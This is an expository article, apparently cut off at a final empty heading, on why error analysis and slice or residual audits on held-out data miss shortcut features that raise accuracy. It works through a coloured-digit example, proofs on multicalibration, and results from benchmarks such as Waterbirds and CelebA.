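# Why error analysis on held-out data misses shortcuts that raise accuracy

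## What are shortcuts, and what does error analysis look at?

In machine learning, a shortcut is an input feature that a trained model uses because it correlates with the correct answer in the training data, although nobody expects that correlation to hold where people will use the model. The standard example is a model that classifies birds in photographs as waterbirds or landbirds by whether there is water in the background. Error analysis means reading through a model's mistakes to find out what is wrong with it. It works poorly for shortcuts that raise accuracy on the test data, because they leave few mistakes that would reveal them.

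### Training and held-out testing

A classifier such as the bird sorter is a function f from an input x (a photograph) to a predicted label. Its developers gather photographs with the correct label y attached, pick a loss function ℓ that scores how wrong a prediction is, and adjust the model's internal parameters until the average loss over the n training examples,

(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)],

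is as low as they can get it. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation. Only predictions and labels enter the average, so a photograph of a duck counts as equally well handled whether the model went by the duck's bill or by the pond. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, trace shortcuts partly to this: the model receives images and labels, and no information about what makes a bird a waterbird.

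A low average error on the training examples proves little by itself, because a large model can memorise them. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and measure the model on those. Ng's practical handbook *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018) divides these held-out data into a development set, for tuning the model and looking at its mistakes, and a test set, for measurement only. Developers usually shuffle the whole collection and split it at random, and an older rule of thumb assigns 70% to training and 30% to testing. Held-out data in this ordinary sense are new examples from the training distribution, with the same associations between features and labels.

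Ng warns against trusting such a split when the model will face different data. In his example, a team trains a cat detector on pictures from websites and gets good results on held-out website pictures, but finds that the detector does poorly on the blurry, badly lit photos that users upload from their phones. He advises teams to choose held-out data that resemble what they expect to get in the future, but concedes that a team with no users yet may not have such data.

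### An association in the data, and a model that relies on it

Waterbirds appear in front of water more often than landbirds do, whether or not a model uses that correlation. A model's reliance on a feature is the degree to which its prediction changes when only that feature changes. For example, if moving a duck from a pond to a forest floor in an edited photo flips the prediction to landbird, the model relies on the background. If the prediction stays the same, the model doesn't rely on the background, however strongly water and waterbirds are correlated in the training set. Images edited this way, with one feature changed and the correct label controlled, are called counterfactual data.

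In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction between "shortcut opportunities", which lie in the data, and the decision rule a model learns. They trained a small fully connected network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to go by position, and it fell to random guessing once the researchers controlled for position. A convolutional network trained on the same images would have had the same shortcut opportunity but could not have used it, because its design keeps it from using position in this way.

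An intended feature is one that the designers want the model to use, in this case the look of the bird itself. A spurious feature, such as the background, is associated with the label in the training distribution, but nobody expects that association to hold where people use the model. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it to make predictions. A counterexample is an example on which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, such as a landbird in front of a lake. The bird sorter is a real case. Steinmann and colleagues report that models trained on Waterbirds, a benchmark that Sagawa and colleagues built around the association between bird type and background, often rely on the background.

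Whether a background is spurious depends only on the task. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to sort photographs by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own characteristics would be spurious. In their formal definition, some input features are relevant to solving the task in the intended way, and any correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, even a perfect one.

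Whether a feature is spurious can also depend on where the model is used. Geirhos and colleagues retell the case of a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and each hospital had its own rate of pneumonia. Each hospital is an environment, a setting in which people collect data, with its own associations between features and labels. The token keeps predicting pneumonia inside the original hospitals as long as their rates stay the same, but it predicts nothing at a new hospital. So defining spurious features by task and defining them by place of use usually identify the same features, but the results can differ. An unintended association that held everywhere the model was used would be spurious by the task definition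 but harmless in practice.

Steinmann and colleagues sort such associations by origin. World-induced associations, such as the one between waterbirds and water, exist before anyone takes a photograph. Sampling-induced associations arise from how people assembled the dataset, for example if a photographer's signature appears on the waterbird pictures but on none of the landbird pictures. Most sampling-induced associations are accidents, often from careless web scraping, but some are deliberate. An attacker can plant a small coloured patch in training images of one class so that the patch later makes the model predict that class, and researchers plant associations in benchmarks to study them.

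The same survey divides methods for detecting shortcuts into four groups: those that study model performance, often assuming that shortcuts are easier to learn than relevant features; those that perturb the input; those that inspect explanations of the model's predictions; and those that use causal analysis. It groups mitigation methods by whether they apply to the dataset, to the model or at prediction time. Error analysis is closest to the performance group, whose methods often need some examples without the shortcut.

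The technical term "shortcut" comes largely from Geirhos and colleagues, and the later survey builds on their description. They used "shortcut learning" to group problems that separate research communities had studied as dataset bias, learning under covariate shift, anti-causal learning or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face. They also found earlier examples in psychology, including rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. For them, a shortcut is the decision rule, not the feature. They describe nested sets of rules. Some of all possible rules fit the training data, some of those also succeed on held-out data from the same source, and fewer still work on shifted data, where the association between the spurious feature and the label differs from training. Shortcut rules are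 those that succeed on the held-out data but fail on the shifted data.

### How practitioners read errors

Ng's version of error analysis takes under two hours. The developer examines about 100 development set examples that the model got wrong and records them in a spreadsheet with one column for each suspected cause. For the cat detector, the columns might be dogs, great cats (lions and panthers that the model mistakes for pets) and blurry images. The developer adds columns as new causes turn up, then calculates the share of errors in each. In Ng's illustration, dogs account for 8% of the errors, great cats for 43% and blur for 61%, with some pictures in two columns. Each share is the largest fraction of errors that fixing that cause could remove. If a detector is 90% accurate and dogs make up 5% of its errors, a perfect fix for dogs raises accuracy to 90.5%. If dogs make up half of the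 errors, the fix raises it to 95%. The team weighs these maximum gains against the work involved and picks what to fix.

Developers use much the same routine for applications built on large language models. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call it the most important activity in evaluation. A domain expert reads records of users' interactions with the system, writes free-form notes on whatever went wrong, then groups the notes into a taxonomy of failures and counts each group. The expert keeps reading until new records show no new kinds of failure. Unlike Ng's routine, this one starts from a representative sample rather than known mistakes, so the expert's judgement takes the place of a label.

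Both routines assume that a single mistake is often one of several related mistakes. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 wrongly placed Montreal north of London and Ulaanbaatar north of Paris. The model may tend to treat cold places as northern ones. If so, questions of this kind form an error slice, which is a describable group of examples on which a model errs more often than it does overall. In the conventional test, given in *GH-ESD* (2025), the group's mean error must exceed the mean error over all examples by more than a set threshold.

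Researchers have automated the search for slices. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) turns each image into a vector in a space shared with text, clusters the images by their vectors, labels and predictions, and then looks for the phrase that best describes each cluster. Across 1,235 test settings, each with at least one slice on which the model was known to do worse, it identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Since it missed most of the slices, finding none is weak evidence that none exists. A more recent method, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), works on models that first predict human-readable concepts and then derive the label from them. It takes the validation examples that the model got wrong, clusters them by the concepts behind the errors, names each slice by its concepts and ranks the slices so that a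 developer can start with the most informative. To repair the model, Eyuboglu and colleagues mention changing the training data or using training methods that aim at robustness.

Residual analysis uses the size and direction of each error. The residual is the true label, coded as a number, minus the model's prediction. If waterbirds are coded as 1 and landbirds as 0, a waterbird to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 has a residual of 0.1, and a landbird with the same prediction has a residual of −0.9. The analyst then searches for a feature that predicts the residual. *Multiaccuracy* (2018) describes an automated auditor that does this, a second learning algorithm (ridge regression or a decision tree) that searches for a function correlated with the first model's residuals. The paper defines the residual as prediction minus label, which only reverses the sign.

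*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a search can find. A language model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to every answer, and 80% of its answers are correct. The residual is the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) minus the confidence, so it is 0.2 on correct answers and −0.8 on wrong ones, and it averages zero. By the usual measure, the confidence is perfectly calibrated. But all the wrong answers confuse minutes with hours, and within that family the average residual is −0.8. A predictor that identified the family would cut the mean squared error from 0.16 to zero.

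Slice discovery and residual analysis both take examples, their correct labels and the model's predictions as input. Eyuboglu and colleagues define the problem this way, with a method receiving a trained classifier and a labelled dataset from the same distribution as the training data. Konforti and colleagues also use the model's intermediate concept predictions, and Zhang and colleagues also use a limited number of human judgements on whether an example belongs to a slice. None of these methods receives a list of the features that the designers meant the model to use.

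### A running example in shape and colour

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), a paper on learning features that stay reliable across environments, gives an example small enough to write out in full. Each image shows a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, in one of two colours, also coded 0 and 1. The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the digit's shape and colour may each match it or not.

| Shape matches Y | Colour matches Y | Probability | Expected count in 10,000 examples |
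|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.6375 | 6,375 |
| yes | no | 0.1125 | 1,125 |
| no | yes | 0.2125 | 2,125 |
| no | no | 0.0375 | 375 |

Shape matches the label with probability 0.6375 + 0.1125 = 0.75, and colour with probability 0.6375 + 0.2125 = 0.85. The two matches are independent, so each entry in the table is a product of these rates or their complements (for example, 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375). The labels are deliberately noisy, so a model that identifies every shape correctly and uses only shape is still wrong on a quarter of the examples. If the designers want a model that recognises digits, shape is the intended feature and colour is the spurious one, even though colour alone predicts the label more accurately in the training distribution, by ten percentage points.

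## Why does a shortcut that lowers test error pass error analysis?

On the held-out digits, a model that uses colour makes fewer mistakes than one that uses shape alone. A developer who reads through the colour-using model's mistakes sees only the images on which colour failed to help, and misses the many that the model got right because of colour.

The argument that such a search will fail has four premises. Let X be the whole input, C the intended features in it (here shape), S the spurious feature (colour) and Y the label.

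1. In the training distribution, S contains information about Y beyond what C contains.
2. The held-out data follow the training distribution.
3. The model uses S nearly as well as possible for predicting Y in that distribution.
4. The analyst has the examples, their labels and the model's predictions, and looks for groups with more errors or larger residuals than elsewhere.

Random splitting makes the held-out data match the training data, and the premise about the analyst holds for the usual methods of slice discovery and residual analysis. The other two premises are less secure, because S may add nothing to C and no real model is quite optimal. But if S adds nothing because it is redundant, the analyst is worse off.

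### Two features that both determine the label

Suppose that the label always matched the digit's shape, and that every 0 were one colour and every 1 another. A model that used only shape and a model that used only colour would then both give the correct label on every image that occurs. Any statistic an analyst calculates from examples, labels and predictions, such as accuracy, the error rate in a slice, or the correlation between the residual and some feature, depends only on the triples (x, y, f(x)). The two models produce the same triples, so every such statistic is the same for both. This happened with the network that sorted stars from moons by their position, because position and shape both determined the label until the researchers varied them separately.

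Noisy labels don't help the analyst. If colour always matched shape but a quarter of the labels were wrong, both models would err on the same quarter of the images. The argument holds as long as the two features always match in the data.

Real data rarely satisfy that condition exactly, but a simulated epidemic comes very close. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) fitted a standard model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the time D that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. Many pairs of values fit the counts equally well but can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong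 held-out performance. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the model's initial parameters.

They looked for the same thing in deep learning by retraining models, changing only the random seed. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the versions differed a good deal in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions. The researchers measured this reliance by correlating each version's gender associations with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation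 ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to test accuracy.

Their experiment with retinal scans is the closest to an ordinary slice analysis. Two models for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, again differing only in the seed, had nearly identical calibration curves (plots of predicted probability against actual disease frequency) on each of the four camera types in the training data. On a fifth type, the curves were clearly different. An analyst who split the held-out scans by camera type would have had no reason to prefer either model.

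These experiments don't establish the strong form, because models with equal accuracy can make different predictions. Pairs of the ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16% of the ordinary ImageNet test images, so they made different errors, and some statistic other than accuracy might have separated them. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, came closer to identical predictions by training several models at once, with a penalty that pushed each to respond to different changes in the input. Three of their models for answering questions about pictures gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the picture.

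Dropping a redundant shortcut should not reduce accuracy, and D'Amour and colleagues have preliminary evidence of that too. Their models for predicting acute kidney injury from hospital records relied on the time of day and on which laboratory tests doctors had ordered. Both depend partly on how a hospital organises its work. When the researchers trained a model without the timestamps, it did just as well on held-out patients.

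"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" distinguishes underspecification from structural failures, in which a model that uses only the right features can't reach the best held-out accuracy. Its example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they suspect are cancerous. A doctor may know things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, so the ink can improve predictions even for a model that reads the lesion perfectly. In the digit data, colour likewise adds information about the label that the digit's shape doesn't provide.

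### What a shortcut gains when it adds information

The weaker form of the argument applies to features like the ink marks. In this form, the two models may be distinguishable, but the one with the shortcut has the lower error, and its remaining errors don't reveal the shortcut.

For squared error, the best possible prediction is the average label given the available features. That is m = E[Y|C] without the spurious feature and r = E[Y|C,S] with it. The error of the model without S splits into two parts:

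Y − m = (Y − r) + (r − m).

Now square both sides and take the average. The cross term, 2·E[(Y − r)(r − m)], is zero, because for any fixed values of C and S the difference r − m is a constant and Y − r averages zero. That leaves

E[(Y − m)²] = E[(Y − r)²] + E[(r − m)²].

So adding S lowers the squared error by E[(E[Y|C,S] − E[Y|C])²]. This can't be negative, and it is zero only if S never changes the expected label once C is known.

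Most classifiers are trained to minimise log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. Average log loss is lowest when the predictions are the true conditional probabilities, and this minimum is the conditional entropy, H(Y|C) without S and H(Y|C,S) with it. Adding S therefore lowers the minimum loss by H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,S), which is the definition of the conditional mutual information I(Y;S|C). This reduction is zero only if S and Y are independent given C.

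The digits show the size of these gains. With shape alone, the best prediction for the probability of label 1 is 0.75 or 0.25, and the squared error is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Shape and colour agree on 6,750 of 10,000 images, and both match the label on 6,375 of these, or 94.4%. They disagree on 3,250 images, and colour matches the label on 2,125 of those, or 65.4%. The best prediction from both features is therefore 0.944 if both are 1, 0.654 if only colour is 1, 0.346 if only shape is 1 and 0.056 if neither is. Its squared error is

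0.675 × 0.944 × 0.056 + 0.325 × 0.654 × 0.346 ≈ 0.109.

Log loss, in natural logarithms, falls from 0.562 to 0.354. The error rate falls from 25% to 15%, because colour now always indicates the more likely label.

However, a spurious feature lowers the error rate only if it is predictive enough to change some of the predicted labels. If colour matched the label on only 70% of images, using it would still improve squared error and log loss, but the more likely label would always be the one that shape indicates, so the error rate would stay at 25%.

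Partial reliance follows the same algebra. A model whose prediction lies a fraction t of the way from m to r has a squared error of

E[(Y − r)²] + (1 − t)²·E[(r − m)²].

The error falls steadily as t rises from 0 to 1, then rises beyond 1, where the model relies on colour more than the training distribution justifies. Error analysis can catch that excess, but not the reliance up to t = 1, because all of it lowers the error.

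Trained networks behave much as the calculation predicts. Lin and colleagues report that a network trained in the ordinary way on coloured digits of this kind reached 86.4% accuracy on the training data, compared with 75.2% for a network trained on shape alone. The order reversed when they changed the association between colour and label.

### Why no input feature predicts the residual

Even if the shortcut lowers the total error, an analyst might hope that the errors that remain correlate with colour. For an optimal model they don't. Let f(X) = E[Y|X] be the best prediction from the whole input, and let g be any function of the input. Then

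E[(Y − f(X))·g(X)] = E[E[Y − f(X) | X]·g(X)] = E[0·g(X)] = 0.

The first step averages over the labels separately for each input, so g(X) is a fixed number. The second step uses the fact that f(X) is the average label for that input. The function g could be the colour of the digit, the presence of water in a photograph or the output of a neural network trained to find errors. If g is 1 inside a slice and 0 outside, the equation implies that the average residual in that slice is zero.

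The proof covers only functions of X. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that uses an X-ray model built elsewhere and also has its own doctors' notes. The notes may well predict the model's residuals, since they can contain information that isn't in the X-ray.

Two formal audits from research on algorithmic fairness test for exactly this kind of correlation. A model f is multiaccurate, by the definition in *Multiaccuracy*, with respect to a class of test functions c, each with values between −1 and 1, if

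E[c(X)·(f(X) − Y)] ≤ α

for every c in the class and some small tolerance α. An optimal model passes for any class of tests, because every c is a possible g in the proof above. On a finite sample the correlations won't be exactly zero, and a flexible enough auditor will eventually fit the noise in the validation data.

Multicalibration is stricter, because it applies the tests separately to the examples that received each predicted value v:

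E[h(X)·(Y − v) | f(X) = v] = 0

for every test h. An optimal model passes this audit as well. Whether f(X) equals v depends only on X, so the product of h(X) and an indicator for f(X) = v is again a function of the input.

Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023) prove in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* that if a model fails a multicalibration audit at some predicted value, then some function in the test class has a lower squared error than the model on the examples with that prediction. The result applies to classes whose functions remain in the class when rescaled or shifted. If the model is calibrated, the converse also holds, so any function in the class that does better on those examples exposes a violation. The audit is therefore a search for predictive information that the model has not yet used, whereas a shortcut is information it already uses. Passing is weak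 evidence if the tests are weak. They also point out that a model that predicts the overall average for everybody approximately passes against even a very large number of randomly chosen groups.

Real models are only nearly optimal, but the result weakens gradually as a model gets further from the optimum. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) bounds the calibration gap for a group attribute. This gap is the average distance between a prediction and the actual frequency of label 1 among examples with that prediction and that attribute. For squared error it is at most 4·√(L(f) − L*), where L(f) is the model's error and L* is the error of the best predictor that has both the input and the attribute. A digit model within 0.0001 of the optimum therefore has a gap of at most 0.04 with respect to colour. The best shape-only model is 0.0785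 from the optimum, and its gap is 0.2625. In the paper's experiments on income data and on records of pretrial defendants in Florida, trained models were fairly close to calibrated for many groups, including groups defined by attributes the models didn't use.

### What survives in a limited class of models

A model may also fall short because its class is too simple to contain E[Y|X]. Let f have the lowest squared error in its class, and suppose the class also contains f + ηh for small positive and negative values of η. The squared error of f + ηh is

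E[(Y − f)²] − 2η·E[(Y − f)·h] + η²·E[h²].

If E[(Y − f)·h] is not zero, the middle term outweighs the last for small η, so one sign of η would give a better model, which contradicts the choice of f. The residual is therefore still uncorrelated with every adjustment the class allows, but it may correlate with others.

Ye and Li (2026) note in *Multicalibration Boosting* that a linear regression's residuals are uncorrelated with each feature in the regression, but that real groups often involve combinations of features or nonlinear patterns. Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better results for groups, since random forests in their simulations often had lower squared error than a linear model but could still have larger bias within subgroups. For the digits, the linear model 0.056 + 0.291·shape + 0.598·colour already reproduces all four of the best predictions.

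*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that for most network sizes, a network with nearly the lowest loss for its size is approximately multicalibrated against smaller networks. The proof shows that if the product of a test function c and the residual averages β, then adding β·c to the prediction and clipping the result to between 0 and 1 lowers the squared error by at least β². A somewhat larger network can make this repair itself. Large improvements can happen at only a limited number of sizes, because squared error can't fall below zero. The theorem applies to networks that nearly minimise the loss, which training doesn't guarantee. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, point out that it also doesn't specify how small the auditing networks have to be. They cite experiments in which models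 with ordinary calibration sometimes did better on multicalibration than models that set aside part of their training data for a separate repair.

So an audit of a real model may well find a remaining correlation. But if the model is the best in its class, any such correlation involves information that the model couldn't fully use, which is unlikely to be a shortcut that the class can represent easily.

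Suppose a network learned colour and ignored shape. It would predict 0.85 or 0.15, with a squared error of 0.1275. An audit with shape as the test function would show that the network neglects the intended feature, because images with shape 1 have label 1 in 75% of cases while the network's predictions for them average only 62%. Adding shape in the best way lowers the squared error to 0.109 but changes no decisions. The repaired model still follows colour whenever the two features disagree, and its error rate is still 15%.

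### Slices of the digits

Slice discovery usually uses error rates rather than average residuals, and error rates can differ between slices even for an optimal model. The digit data give these error rates for slices that depend only on the input.

| Slice | Share of images | Error when following colour | Error when following shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either colour | 50% each | 15% | 25% |
| Either shape | 50% each | 15% | 25% |
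| Shape and colour agree | 67.5% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Shape and colour disagree | 32.5% | 34.6% | 65.4% |

The model that follows colour makes 1,500 errors on 10,000 images, and 1,125 of them are on the 3,250 images where shape and colour disagree. Slicing by whether the two disagree reveals this concentration of errors, but slicing by colour alone, the feature at fault, or by shape alone reveals nothing. Any slice discovery method that could represent the combination of shape and colour should flag these images.

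But the images in this slice are hard to classify because two noisy features indicate different labels. No model using only these two features can have an error rate below 34.6% on them. The optimal model's probabilities imply the same figure, since it assigns 0.654 to the label that colour indicates.

Gollakota and colleagues prove a theorem that formalizes this observation. When a model predicts probability p, it implies an estimate of its own squared error, p(1 − p). For the digits, this is about 0.05 where the features agree and 0.23 where they disagree. The theorem shows that anyone who can predict a model's loss better than the model's own estimate has in effect found a multicalibration violation. For squared error, violations can also be used to predict the loss better, except at predictions near 0.5, where the loss is about the same whichever label is true. An optimal model has no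 violations, so a slice-finding tool can identify its hard cases but can't improve on the model's estimate of how hard they are.

A person who knows that shape is the intended feature might instead ask why colour does better than shape on the flagged slice. That question depends on knowing what the designers wanted, because the error rates are much lower for colour. Slices defined by both the label and the input can show very different results.

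### Repair and model selection

Suppose the developer now tries to fix the flagged slice. In Ng's spreadsheet, the column for disagreements would hold 75% of the errors, so a perfect fix would raise accuracy from 85% to just over 96%, but no such fix exists. If the developer makes the model follow shape on those images, its error there rises from 34.6% to 65.4%, and its overall error goes back up to 25%. Collecting more disagreements from the same source doesn't help, because colour is still right in about 65% of them. Giving the existing ones more weight in training doesn't help either, because it leaves the proportion of labels within the slice unchanged.

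The same tools do find a fault in the shape-only model, which is the one the designers wanted. We can audit it with a test function that is +1 for colour 1 and −1 for colour 0. Of the images with colour 1, 85% have label 1, but the model's predictions for them average 0.5875. The average product of the test function and the residual is 0.2625, a large violation. Applying the repair step from *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* once lowers the prediction for an image with shape 1 and colour 0 from 0.75 to 0.4875, and raises the prediction for shape 0 and colour 1 from 0.25 to 0.5125. Because both predictions have crossed one half, the digit classifier now follows colour on every image where the two features disagree, and its held-out error drops from 25% to 15%.

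The procedure in *Multiaccuracy* repeats this audit and repair until no correlation above the tolerance remains. In the paper's experiments on gender detection, medical diagnosis and income, this improved accuracy for groups on which the original model had done badly, even though the procedure didn't receive group membership as a feature. But the procedure adds whatever predicts the residual in the validation data, and it can't distinguish an underserved group from a spurious feature that the model correctly left out. *Multiaccuracy* recommends validation data that reflect the true population, which would help with the digits only if the association with colour were different in those data.

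Choosing between finished models has the same result. If a developer trains one digit model on shape and another on both features, then keeps the one with the higher held-out accuracy, they keep the second, which scores 85% against 75% for the first. A larger held-out set only makes that choice more certain. When the shortcut is redundant, the two models score about the same, and small random differences determine which one is kept. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 BERT models on sentence pairs in which word overlap no longer indicated whether one sentence follows from the other. The models' ranking on ordinary test data had a correlation of only 0.07 with their ranking on these pairs.

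## When do errors give a shortcut away?

Colour lowers the error on the digits because shape alone is wrong on a quarter of them. If shape always matched the label and colour still matched it on only 85% of images, a model that used shape would make no mistakes, while a model that followed colour would make 1,500 on 10,000 images, all on counterexamples. Colour would then add no information about the label beyond what shape gives, contrary to the premise, and error analysis should work. The mistakes would have a single describable cause, and fixing it would raise accuracy from 85% to 100%.

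Photographs of birds are closer to this case than to the noisy digits, since a clear view of a bird is normally enough to identify it. Models trained on such photographs still often rely on the background.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with photographs of land or water. They divided this and two other datasets into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and measured accuracy in the worst group as well as overall. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the model classifies hair as blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. In MultiNLI, the model labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never", which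 is common among the contradictions.

| Benchmark | Smallest group in the training data | Overall test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 images | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 images | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 entailments with a negation, of 206,175 pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These results are for ordinary training, which minimises the average loss. The overall figures describe performance on the training distribution, but the official held-out images of Waterbirds come from a different one. Konforti and colleagues report that the official validation and test sets are balanced across the groups, so the association between bird and background is gone. A developer who reads through mistakes on those images will therefore see far more counterexamples than the training distribution would supply.

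Konforti and colleagues wanted to find errors under the training distribution, so they pooled the two official sets and drew a new validation set with the same mix as the training data. The table gives their ordinary network's accuracy in each cell and the number of errors calculated from it.

| Photograph | Images | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 2,722 | 99.4% | about 16 |
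| Landbird on water | 155 | 83.2% | 26 |
| Waterbird on land | 44 | 75.0% | 11 |
| Waterbird on water | 775 | 96.1% | about 30 |

The network misclassifies 18.6% of the counterexamples and 1.3% of the other images, so counterexamples account for about 45% of the errors even though they are only 5.4% of the images. In Ng's spreadsheet, birds on the wrong background would be among the first categories of error to fix. So error analysis can find a shortcut even when the held-out data has the same associations as the training data, as long as the model makes mistakes that the intended feature could have prevented.

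The developer still has to compare bird and background. Slicing by background alone gives error rates of 6.0% on water and 1.0% on land, and more than half of the errors on water are images of waterbirds. A developer who saw only those two rates might conclude that water scenes are hard to classify and collect more of them.

### Why training favours the shortcut

Minimising the average loss often fails to favour the bird over the background, even when the bird always determines the label. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) gives two separate reasons for this failure. The paper studies linear classifiers on deliberately easy tasks, in which the intended features determine the label perfectly, a linear boundary separates the classes, and the spurious feature is only partly predictive.

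One has to do with geometry. A max-margin classifier has the smallest weights that still put every training example on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. Linear classifiers trained by gradient descent approach it under some conditions if training goes on long enough. On handwritten digits, the researchers found that the weights needed to separate the classes by the intended features alone grew with the number of training examples. Let ρ be the size of the weights needed to separate only the counterexamples in this way, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples. Since counterexamples are few, ρ is small. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority and small weights on the intended features for the rest. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w satisfies

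1 − 2√ρ ≤ w ≤ 1/ρ − 1.

When ρ = 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the spurious feature moves an example's score by at least 1.2. This is enough to push an example with a margin of 1 across the boundary. As ρ approaches 1, the upper bound forces the weight towards zero.

The other reason is the order in which gradient descent learns. At the start of training, all examples have roughly the same loss and contribute equally to the gradient. If the spurious feature matches the label with probability p, the net gradient on its weight is proportional to 2p − 1, or 0.7 for a feature that matches 85% of the time. Mismatched examples could correct the weight later in training, but by then the losses are small and so are the updates. The influence of the spurious feature relative to the intended ones shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so increasing t from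 a thousand to a million only halves it. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on neural networks by duplicating the majority examples until they outnumbered the counterexamples ten to one. Duplication leaves the geometry of the data unchanged, but the networks trained on the duplicated data were more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced original.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, give a similar account of deep networks. Once a network fits the majority confidently by its shortcut, the loss on those examples flattens out and does little to push the network towards the intended features. It then overfits the remaining counterexamples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that enlarging a model well beyond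 the point of zero training error can improve average test error and still hurt minority groups. They trace this to a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible, since a model that uses the shortcut only has to memorise the counterexamples. Giving the minority more weight failed in these large models, but discarding part of the majority worked.

Memorisation also leaves too few training errors to reveal the shortcut. The models in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* classified at least 99.9% of training examples correctly even in the worst group. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) searches for shortcuts in held-out data for this reason.

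### What giving up the shortcut costs

Whether the intended feature suffices depends on what a model can learn from the data it has, and not only on what a person can see in the image. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* offers a way to check, because it compares ordinary training with a method that discourages the shortcut. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, replaces the average loss with the average loss in the worst group:

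max over groups g of E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | g].

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a network to reduce its loss on the worst group, needs a group label for every training example, so someone must already have identified the spurious feature. Alone, it did nothing for CelebA and almost nothing for MultiNLI, because a network that has memorised its training data has almost no loss in any group. It worked when something kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, such as a strong penalty on large weights. With that penalty, worst-group accuracy was 84.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 21.3% for ordinary training, and 86.7% on CelebA, compared with 37.8%.

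GroupDRO lowered overall accuracy on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. On Waterbirds, without the strong penalty, it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% and left overall accuracy at 97.4%. On CelebA, with the penalty, overall accuracy was 93.5% for GroupDRO and 95.8% for ordinary training. A developer who chose between the CelebA models by held-out accuracy would pick the ordinarily trained one, which does badly on blond men.

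Li and colleagues found a similar contrast with generative classifiers, which learn what examples of each class look like and then choose the class under which a new example is most probable. They chose all settings by accuracy on data from the training distribution. On Waterbirds, the generative classifier was more accurate than an ordinary network both on such data (96.8% vs. 88.8%) and in the worst group (79.4% vs. 32.2%). On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, it was more accurate in the worst group (61.4% vs. 53.3%) but much less accurate on data from the training distribution (79.8% vs. 90.6%). The two kinds of model differ in more than their reliance on shortcuts, so the loss of almost eleven points on CivilComments doesn't measure exactly how much accuracy the shortcut added.

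*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect such losses in performance. It proves a trade-off between test loss and the strength of the spurious correlation a regression model learns, which implies that learning the correlation can improve performance on the training distribution. So a task can look like Waterbirds to a person but behave like the noisy digits for a model with limited data.

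### Slices defined with the label

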